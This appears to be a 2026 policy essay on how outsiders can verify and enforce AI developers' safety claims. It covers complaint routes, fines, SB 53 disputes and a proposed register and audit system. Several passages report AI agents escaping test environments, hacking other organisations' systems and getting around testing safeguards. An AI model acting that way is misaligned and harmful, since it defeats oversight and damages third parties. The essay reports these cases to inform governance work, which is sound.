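Paris and colleagues seem right that these systems can create misplaced trust, but much depends on how companies describe the results. A company would mislead people with a badge saying "cryptographically verified as safe", but not by reporting that "this version refused at least 97% of the requests in this test on 3 March", which would also invite readers to ask about the test. Paris and colleagues don't reject verification, but they want technical and non-technical methods to develop together.

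### Proofs that only specialists can read

Anyone with a decent computer can download FlashProve's software and check a proof, but most people won't know why they should believe a result of "valid". Pogorelec reports that FlashProve exists as a paper, a formal version in the proof language Lean, and running code, and that its makers don't promise that the three match. Specialists still have to read the formal statements and confirm that they mean what people think they mean.

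This falls short of the standard the German court set for voting machines, because citizens can't check the essential steps without expert knowledge. It comes closer to Lazar's standard, which requires only that reasonably competent members of the community be able to check. A public proof also has an advantage over a report by an auditor with private access, because any specialist in any country can check the proof without asking the developer. A citizen who distrusts one evaluator can therefore turn to a university or a rival company. Attestations have less of this advantage, since everyone who checks one has to trust the same manufacturer.

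Citizens also need to know what a proof shows. A developer could publish each proof with a plain-language sentence giving the model version, the test, the pass mark and the date, followed by the proof's assumptions. A specialist would have to confirm that the sentence matches the formal statement being proved, but people who don't understand cryptography could still question the pass mark, for example by asking why a model that fails 3% of the time should pass.

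## Acting on evidence of a breach

Outsiders who discover that a developer has broken a rule have to persuade an authority, a court or the developer's customers to act, because they can't fine the developer or order it to change themselves. Suppose a journalist obtains reliable records showing that the developer in the example never ran the tests it described in its system card. She has several options, but most of the people who could act on her evidence don't have to tell her why if they decide not to.

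### Where to take the evidence

In the EU, a member of the public can complain to the AI Office. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes three channels that the European Commission opened when its enforcement powers began in August 2026: one for the public, one for companies that build on other firms' models, and one for whistleblowers. The AI Act requires authorities to take complaints into account, but doesn't entitle the person complaining to a decision. Under the EU treaties, citizens who write to an EU institution have a right to an answer, but it could be just an acknowledgement.

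National authorities handle most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, so someone who wants to report an unlabelled deepfake may not know where to send the complaint.

In the United States, the journalist can send her records to a state attorney general, who decides whether to investigate and doesn't have to tell her the decision. Even if the attorney general does nothing, the journalist can't enforce the frontier AI law herself. Illinois allows only its Attorney General to sue, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. California's SB 53 has the same restriction, and New York's law doesn't give private individuals a right to sue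 either.

People harmed by a product can sue under ordinary law. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that two legal groups filed seven cases on behalf of teenagers and adults, with claims including wrongful death. A court has to deal with such claims, but it will ask whether the company caused the harm, not whether it followed its safety framework. The journalist hasn't been harmed, so she has no case of this kind.

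Private lawsuits can still produce evidence that others can use. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups wrote to California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, about evidence from the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), it asked him to revisit an agreement that had let OpenAI restructure as a for-profit business.

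Customers or shareholders who lost money because of a false statement about safety may also be able to sue. A shareholder generally has to show that the statement mattered to investors and caused the loss. California's Unfair Competition Law lets customers who lost money seek repayment and a court order, but not penalties. No court seems to have ruled on whether they could use it to enforce SB 53.

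State officials can sue over false statements without having lost money themselves. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they had concealed serious risks of ChatGPT (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The complaint has ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

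Finally, the journalist can publish what she has found, whether or not she also files a complaint. Publication lets other people check her evidence and puts pressure on the company to reply, but it doesn't lead to an official finding.

| Route | Who decides | Must the complainant get an answer? | Is the outcome published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the AI Office | European Commission | A reply, but not a decision on the complaint | Not necessarily, for duties on models |
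| Referral to a state attorney general | The attorney general, then a court if the state sues | No | If the state sues or announces a result |
| Private lawsuit over harm | Judge or jury | The court must rule unless the case settles or the plaintiff drops it | Rulings usually; settlements often not |
| Consumer or shareholder claim over a false statement | Judge or jury | Same | Same |
| Publication | Readers, customers and investors | No | The evidence is public, but there is no official finding |

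### What a breach can cost

| Law | Maximum penalty | Who can seek or impose it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General only |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General |
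| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General only |

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) says EU fines for refusing to provide information or access to a model are limited to 1% or €7.5 million, but Article 101 of the AI Act sets the 3% limit for those cases too. A lower limit would have given companies with something to hide a reason to refuse.

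The EU's percentage cap exceeds its fixed cap of €15 million once a company's turnover passes €500 million. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU maximum would be $600 million. The same company would take in enough revenue to cover California's maximum for one violation in about 26 minutes. Fines for several violations could add up, but a large developer probably has more to fear from the publicity, or from an order to change how it works. The Commission can also restrict a model or remove it from the market. In September 2026, a Commission spokesman mentioned recalls when asked about OpenAI's agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) calls this a first.

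### The Commission's first information requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each request was titled "Simple request for information". Developers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their additional duties.

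The requests went to more than 30 companies around the world and mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also lists cybersecurity as a topic. The Commission didn't name the companies and has not published their answers. It doesn't appear to have announced a formal investigation or a fine under these powers by early December.

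Not every provider received a request. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said this was because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some developers, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Outsiders can't treat a request as a sign of suspicion, or the lack of one as a sign of good conduct, because the Commission may already have been talking to the developers that worry it most.

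In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. It isn't clear whether these requests were part of the August batch. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen said the office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

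Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act's duties apply to models that companies place on the EU market, while some of OpenAI's agents ran on models it was still testing. If the Commission closes the matter without explanation, the public won't know whether the companies behaved well or the law didn't apply.

### The allegations under SB 53

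The first public allegation that a developer had broken SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated High for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating required safeguards against misalignment, meaning measures to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute.

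OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model had both High cyber risk and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It accepted that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report published with the model. It also said its tests and experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but conceded it had no definitive way to measure it.

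The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, didn't find the wording ambiguous.

The public documents don't settle what the framework's wording meant or how autonomous the model was. The critics have the better argument about timing, since OpenAI wrote the framework and could have revised it first. If a company can excuse a breach by pointing to its own unclear wording, it has little reason to write clearly. A court might still find OpenAI's interpretation reasonable.

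The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. Nearly ten months later, it does not appear to have published a finding.

In September, The Midas Project made a second allegation, reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, and hadn't done so for its Astra models. This allegation could be easier to resolve than the first, because people can check whether a document was published. The main questions would be whether OpenAI had promised a separate document and whether its system card already contained enough information. No official finding on this allegation seems to be public either.

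### From the Hugging Face attack to a lawsuit

The most serious official action so far concerns an incident that SB 53 didn't cover. Pho (2026) explains in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53. OpenAI itself disclosed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and later asked California for a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

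Officials turned to more general powers. On 4 August, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI in a letter sent by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They accused the company of failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. California opened a formal investigation the same month and served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, in late September. The California Attorney General's office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

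California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law but not SB 53, though an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute. The state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed signs that agents had escaped, misled the public about its safeguards, and failed to follow its internal policies.

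According to the state, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number doesn't show how serious the incidents were. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all of them and answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesman said every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge and that the company had engaged constructively with the office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

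*California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation and court orders on how OpenAI tests models. The total could depend heavily on what the court counts as a violation. The maximum would be $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control, but $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers.

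The public learned about the 80 alleged incidents from the lawsuit, because a court complaint is a public document, and can now watch OpenAI respond. SB 53's reporting rules had not made the allegations public, since they keep incident reports confidential.

### Why a visible breach may go unpunished

Authorities have few people for this work. Before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. An office of that size can't pursue every credible complaint, and a contested case against a large developer could occupy much of its staff for years.

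Vague duties make such cases riskier. A prosecutor who sued over GPT-5.3-Codex would have to prove what an unclear sentence meant and prove a fact about the model that OpenAI says nobody can yet measure definitively. Even a win might bring only $1 million. The older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance allow larger claims and don't depend on the wording of a company's framework, which may help explain why California chose them.

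A case may also end in an agreement that the public can't read. Private parties often settle confidentially, and a settlement can end a case before the documents come out in court. In the EU, the Commission can turn a developer's promises to reduce a systemic risk into legally binding commitments and close the matter without finding a breach. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often end investigations by offering to change their behaviour. The AI Act doesn't expressly require the Commission to publish such a decision about a model.

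Regulators may also prefer dialogue to formal enforcement. The European Commission calls technical dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and says it may use formal powers where dialogue isn't sufficient. Its record with online platforms suggests that punishment will be slow. It opened proceedings against X within months of the Digital Services Act's main duties taking effect in 2023, but imposed no fine until December 2025. It did name X, but it hasn't named the companies that received its AI requests.

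### Dialogue and the right to contest

Regulators have good reason to start with dialogue. Developers know things that regulators don't, and they are more likely to admit a problem early if the admission won't immediately lead to a fine. Dialogue can also get a weak safeguard fixed in days, while a lawsuit might take years. The Commission says its dialogues have aimed to improve how providers assess and reduce risks, but outsiders can't check whether practices did improve.

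Talks also seem to need a credible threat behind them. The AI Office had been in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic since July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*), but it reportedly still had to demand information formally. In California, Attorney General Bonta announced in October 2025 that long negotiations over OpenAI's restructuring had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). Just over a year later, he sued the company for putting growth ahead of safety. The negotiations may have achieved other things, but the coalition that asked him in May to revisit the agreement had some reason for concern.

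*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) raises a deeper objection to leaving these matters to companies and officials. People disagree about what the public interest requires, so whoever decides can make mistakes or overlook some groups. Companies that consult the public usually choose the participants and the questions, and can ignore the answers. The paper draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argued that citizens need to be able to use bodies such as courts and ombudsmen to challenge decisions that don't serve the public interest. The prospect of a challenge gives those in power a reason to listen to the public.

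Cohen and Suzor identify three conditions for this: people must be able to organise, power must be divided, and the public must have independent sources of information. The Midas Project shows that people can organise around SB 53. The other two conditions are less well met, because the group relied heavily on OpenAI's own documents and only one official in California can sue for the law's penalties. Cohen and Suzor write mainly about decisions inside companies, but their argument applies at least as well to an official who decides on the public's behalf not to enforce a law.

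Letting anyone sue any developer could lead to weak lawsuits that use up safety staff's time and make companies less candid, and Cohen and Suzor accept that not every decision should be equally open to challenge. A more modest option would be a right to a reasoned answer. EU data protection law has a similar right. Someone who complains that a company misused her personal data can go to court if the authority doesn't update her within three months. If SB 53 had included a similar rule for credible complaints, the Attorney General could still have declined to sue over GPT-5.3-Codex, but would have had to say whether the reason was OpenAI's reading of the framework, a lack of evidence or a lack of staff.

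## What a public verification system would need

Someone who wants to check the developer's claim about testing has to find the right framework, work out which laws applied, look for an old version that may no longer be online, and write to an authority that may not answer. A public verification system would connect these steps. One possible design has six parts.

| Part | Job | Who could run it | Does it need a new law? |
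|---|---|---|---|
| Register | List every duty of every developer, with the document meant to satisfy it | A small secretariat that several authorities share | Only for information that isn't already public |
| Archive | Keep a dated copy of every version, including withdrawn ones | Libraries or universities in at least two countries | Mostly no |
| Common format | Give test reports, audits and incident reports the same fields everywhere | The authorities, with help from the OECD | Only to make companies use it |
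| Auditors and their fund | Check companies' conduct without taking their money directly | An independent overseer of auditors | Yes |
| Researcher access | Let approved outsiders test models and read internal records | The same overseer | Yes |
| Record of findings | Publish each finding, the company's reply and the authority's decision | The secretariat | Yes, to make companies and authorities reply |

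### How the parts fit together

Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker that would show each company's policies, the regulations that apply to it, its lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. A register organised by duty would also show which documents are missing. Each entry could have one of four labels: published, received by the authority, not required, or overdue. The second label would disclose almost nothing confidential, because the AI Office could confirm that it has a developer's model report without revealing any of its contents.

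"Not required" would need a reason, which the developer would have to sign. This would avoid the ambiguity of New York City's hiring law.

The archive should be separate from the secretariat, so that nobody who edits the register can also edit the evidence. Companies could also deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each unredacted document, which would let a court confirm years later that it was reading the original.

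*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, offers a starting point for the common format. It suggests that verification records cover the company's commitments, who assessed them, the scope of testing, the findings, the remaining risks and a date for review. Incident reports would share fields for what happened, which systems were involved, and the type and severity of harm. Both kinds of record should also name the exact version of the model. Countries and states could use the same form while keeping their own deadlines and definitions.

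Suppose the developer releases another model in 2029, when all six parts exist, and again says that it tested the model first.

1. The secretariat opens a register entry for each duty the release triggers. The developer links its system card to the relevant part of its framework, and the archive saves both.
2. The AI Office confirms that it has received the model report.
3. The overseer assigns an auditor, who discovers that the developer finished two of its twelve tests after the launch.
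4. The secretariat publishes this finding. The developer has 30 days to reply, and says that the delay was harmless.
5. The authority responsible for the duty has 90 days to announce what it will do and why.
6. Approved researchers rerun the two late tests and add their results.

A journalist could read all this on one page, including any disagreement. The first step is the weak point, because the secretariat can't open an entry for a model it doesn't know about. Auditors and whistleblowers would still be the main way to learn about models that a company uses only internally.

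### Paying auditors from a common fund

Brundage and colleagues list several groups other than the audited company that could pay for an audit, including insurers, regulators, business customers and the whole industry through a levy. They don't recommend one yet because there is little evidence about how well each option works.

A levy seems better suited than insurance to checking legal duties. Insurers want accurate audits because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But their losses stop at the policy limit, and a catastrophe could cause damage far beyond it. They also have little reason to care about a breach that is unlikely to lead to a claim, such as a late transparency report.

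The Just Security essay also favours an industry-wide fund, and compares it to the funds that expanded internet access. Its author sat on Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. Only Meta contributes to the trust that funds the board. The author says this hasn't compromised the board's independence, but still regards it as a vulnerability.

The law should set the levy as a share of revenue, so that a company can't cut its payment after a bad audit. The overseer should choose the auditor, perhaps at random from those with the right skills and no conflict of interest. It should also have a second auditor repeat some audits, and it should remove auditors whose work is poor.

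This gives the overseer a lot of power. Brundage and colleagues propose that several governments be able to appoint and remove its board members, that its funding come from varied sources, and that it include many people from outside the AI and auditing industries. Varied funding matters even with a levy, because an overseer whose income grows with AI companies' revenue has some interest in their growth.

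### What to keep secret, and from whom

Companies call many things confidential, but the reasons for secrecy differ, and so do the remedies.

Redacting *trade secrets*, such as a training method, protects a company's investment. These secrets usually lose value as the technology advances, so a redaction could expire after two years unless the company justifies renewing it. Redacting *personal data*, such as users' conversations in an incident log, protects individuals. Publishing this data doesn't become harmless with time, but auditors can often remove the names or publish only totals. Redacting *security-sensitive details* protects the wider public. A company can usually describe a software flaw after fixing it, but it may never be safe to publish instructions for making a virus more dangerous.

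An embarrassing test result doesn't belong in any of these categories. Each redaction should therefore be labelled with its category, approver and expiry date. An independent reviewer should also read the full text and report whether the redactions are reasonable, as METR has done for one company document.

Different readers could then see different amounts.

| Tier | What its members see | What they can check about the claim |
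|---|---|---|
| The public | Framework, system card, audit summary, register and labels on redactions | Whether the documents exist, agree with each other and arrived on time; what the threshold was; what the auditor concluded |
| Vetted experts | Test questions, full results, logs without names, and the model itself in a secure setting | Whether the tests suited the danger, whether the results support the conclusion, and whether a rerun gives the same answer |
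| The regulator | Anything it can legally demand, including internal models and interviews with staff | Whether staff followed the framework, whether the company hid a bad result, and whether the model on sale is the tested one |

Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for audit reports. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, while the public would get a summary with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

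The middle tier is the hardest to set up. If companies choose the experts, they can exclude their critics, and a government could do the same. The overseer could publish its selection criteria and let rejected applicants appeal. Experts also need a setting where the company can't watch their tests and secrets can't leak. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has tried software for this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. For now, most experts would have to work on the company's premises or on monitored devices.

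European researchers can now apply for data about the risks ChatGPT creates, because the Commission has designated it as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. This data is unlikely to include OpenAI's tests before a release.

### Whether the regulator's check is enough

There is a good case for leaving verification to the regulator. It can demand documents, interviews and access to models, while a journalist can only request them. Companies may admit more in private, and secrets are safer when fewer people know them. Most citizens couldn't judge a test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. They already rely on officials to supervise banks in confidence. American banks aren't allowed to reveal the ratings that examiners give them, partly because a bad rating could start a run. If a regulator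 does its job badly, voters can punish the politicians responsible.

Banking also shows what is wrong with this argument. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had noticed weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. Depositors found this out after the bank collapsed. Waiting for results is an even worse way to judge an AI regulator, because the first bad result could be a catastrophe and a run of good ones could be luck. Banks also publish audited accounts, so their customers aren't relying on the supervisor alone.

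A regulator may also know less than its powers suggest. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported in July 2026 that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, said the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face "from a corporate blog". Access may improve now that the office's mandatory powers have taken effect.

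There are good reasons to keep much of the evidence secret. Citizens don't need to see the questions in a biological weapons test, as long as they know that the regulator checked, what it concluded and roughly why. Someone outside the regulator should also recheck a sample of its decisions, as New York's State Comptroller did with the hiring law.

### An international body, national authorities or private verifiers

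The system could be built around any of three kinds of institution.

| | International body | Network of national authorities | Licensed private verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Free of any one company, but relies on member states for money and access | Free of companies, but some governments promote or use the models they check | Poor if companies pay, better with a common fund |
| Expertise | Would have to recruit from the same small pool as everyone else | Strong in a few countries, thin in most | Probably the strongest, though each firm tends to specialise |
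| Reach | Member countries only | Strong legal powers at home, few abroad | Wherever a law or an invitation lets them in |
| Cost | High at the start, but one test could serve many countries | High if each country repeats the tests | Low for governments, though competition could reduce quality as well as price |

An international body has the most political attention. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September 2026 for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards as a reason to act. But the United States opposes international regulation because it fears slowing innovation, according to Uuk's newsletter. In July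 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, which The Next Web called light on specifics. A body without the United States and China would have no legal right to enter most of the companies it was meant to check.

National authorities can compel companies to cooperate, so they are the best choice if a country can have only one of the three. Their main weakness is that they are uneven. For example, 高 reported that most EU member states were at least seven months late in naming a contact point for AI enforcement.

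Private verifiers can hire faster and pay more than most governments. But all the founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that sets shared standards for this work, are in the United States or the UK. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese models that outsiders had tested before release. Data laws and political rivalry would make it hard for a British firm to inspect a developer in Beijing.

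Combining the three seems better than choosing one. National authorities would supply the legal power, private verifiers would do most of the testing, and a small international secretariat would run the register. The secretariat would not need the right to inspect anyone, so countries that reject an international inspector might still join. When institutions share the work, each may blame another if something goes wrong, so every entry in the register should name one authority that has to answer for that duty.

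### How much capacity exists

Pisonero Hernández says in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that most of the roughly 40 people in the office's safety unit have technical backgrounds. The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates frontier models. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the EU announced another 38 people for the office at the end of July. Even if all 38 joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 people. Christoph notes that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

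Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written when the office was slightly smaller, put the office's budget at €46.5 million. The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, but it has no power to make companies cooperate. Its American counterpart has substantially fewer resources, according to Brundage and colleagues. They estimated that METR had 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20, and that only a few hundred people across all such organisations worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI.

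The World Internet Conference report compared 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. It rated each country on 22 indicators and counted those with "relatively stable arrangements".

| Arrangement | Share of the 24 countries |
|---|---|
| Disclosure, transparency reports and records of safety commitments | More than 40% |
| Independent verification and continuing review of compliance | More than 40% |
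| Reporting of incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Mutual recognition of certificates, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement | Less than 30% |
| Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders | Less than 30% |

Roughly ten of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for independent verification, and about six had them for incident reporting. These figures probably overstate how common such arrangements are worldwide, because 13 of the 24 countries are high-income and the selection favoured countries with enough public information to assess. A stable arrangement isn't necessarily effective. The contributors include several AI developers, among them Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, though the ratings cover countries, not companies.

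### What it might cost each year

The cost of the audits is the number of developers, times the releases each makes in a year, times the cost of one audit.

The number of developers depends on which ones are counted. The AI Safety Index covers nine companies, the Foundation Model Transparency Index covers 13, and the AI Office sent its August requests to more than 30. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, then GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Astra in September, or about five releases a year. Many developers release fewer. The costs per audit are Brundage and colleagues' estimates for their two lowest assurance levels.

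| | Developers | Releases each | Audits | Cost per audit | Total for audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 2 | 18 | $300,000 | $5.4 million |
| Middle | 13 | 4 | 52 | $600,000 | $31.2 million |
| High | 30 | 6 | 180 | $1 million | $180 million |

The register, archive and overseer might need 40 staff. At $300,000 each, including offices and equipment, they would add $12 million a year. The staff count and the cost per person are both guesses. With them, the whole system would cost about $17 million, $43 million or $192 million a year. If every audit used as much computing as METR's investigation at OpenAI, the high figure would rise by $72 million.

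Companies could afford any of these sums. A 0.1% levy on a developer's $20 billion in revenue would raise $20 million, so levies on three developers of that size would more than cover the middle version. That version would also cost less than the UK already spends on its institute.

Finding the people would be harder. Apollo expected to send six evaluators to OpenAI for four months, or two years of work for one person. If each audit took that much effort, the low version would need 36 full-time evaluators, the middle one 104 and the high one 360. The high version could occupy the world's entire specialist workforce. Automation might reduce the work, but for the next few years it would probably be better to audit the leading companies properly than 30 companies badly. Auditing each company annually and checking a random sample of its releases would also take far fewer people than auditing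 every release.

### What to build first

A university or nonprofit could start the register and archive in early 2027 without needing permission, using documents that companies already publish. That year, New York and Illinois will begin listing the large frontier developers that have filed with them, which would give the register its first official entries.

The next step would be for state agencies and the AI Office to agree on the common format and confirm which confidential reports they have received. The fund should come soon afterwards, because Illinois's first mandatory audits start in 2028 and changing who pays will be easier before developers and auditors have established working relationships. Researcher access and compulsory replies can follow once the overseer has some experience of protecting secrets. An international agreement could come last, since the other parts don't depend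 on it.

Systems like this often decay. *Full Disclosure*, by Fung, Graham and Weil, studied 18 policies that require organisations to publish specific facts, such as car safety ratings and reports on drinking water, and found that they were more likely to weaken than to improve. The policies that grew stronger had organised groups of users, benefited at least some of the organisations that had to disclose, and produced information people could understand. The information also had to arrive when people could act on it. The colour-coded terrorism warnings that the US government introduced in 2002 did not meet this condition, because most people had no idea what to do when the colour changed.

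The register would need people who use it to make decisions. A hospital could look up a developer before buying its model, and an insurer could do so before setting a premium. Governments could require a complete entry from any company that wants a public contract. Developers would benefit from filling in one form instead of several. If buyers and journalists still rarely use the register after its first year, its builders should find out why before they ask a legislature for a levy.
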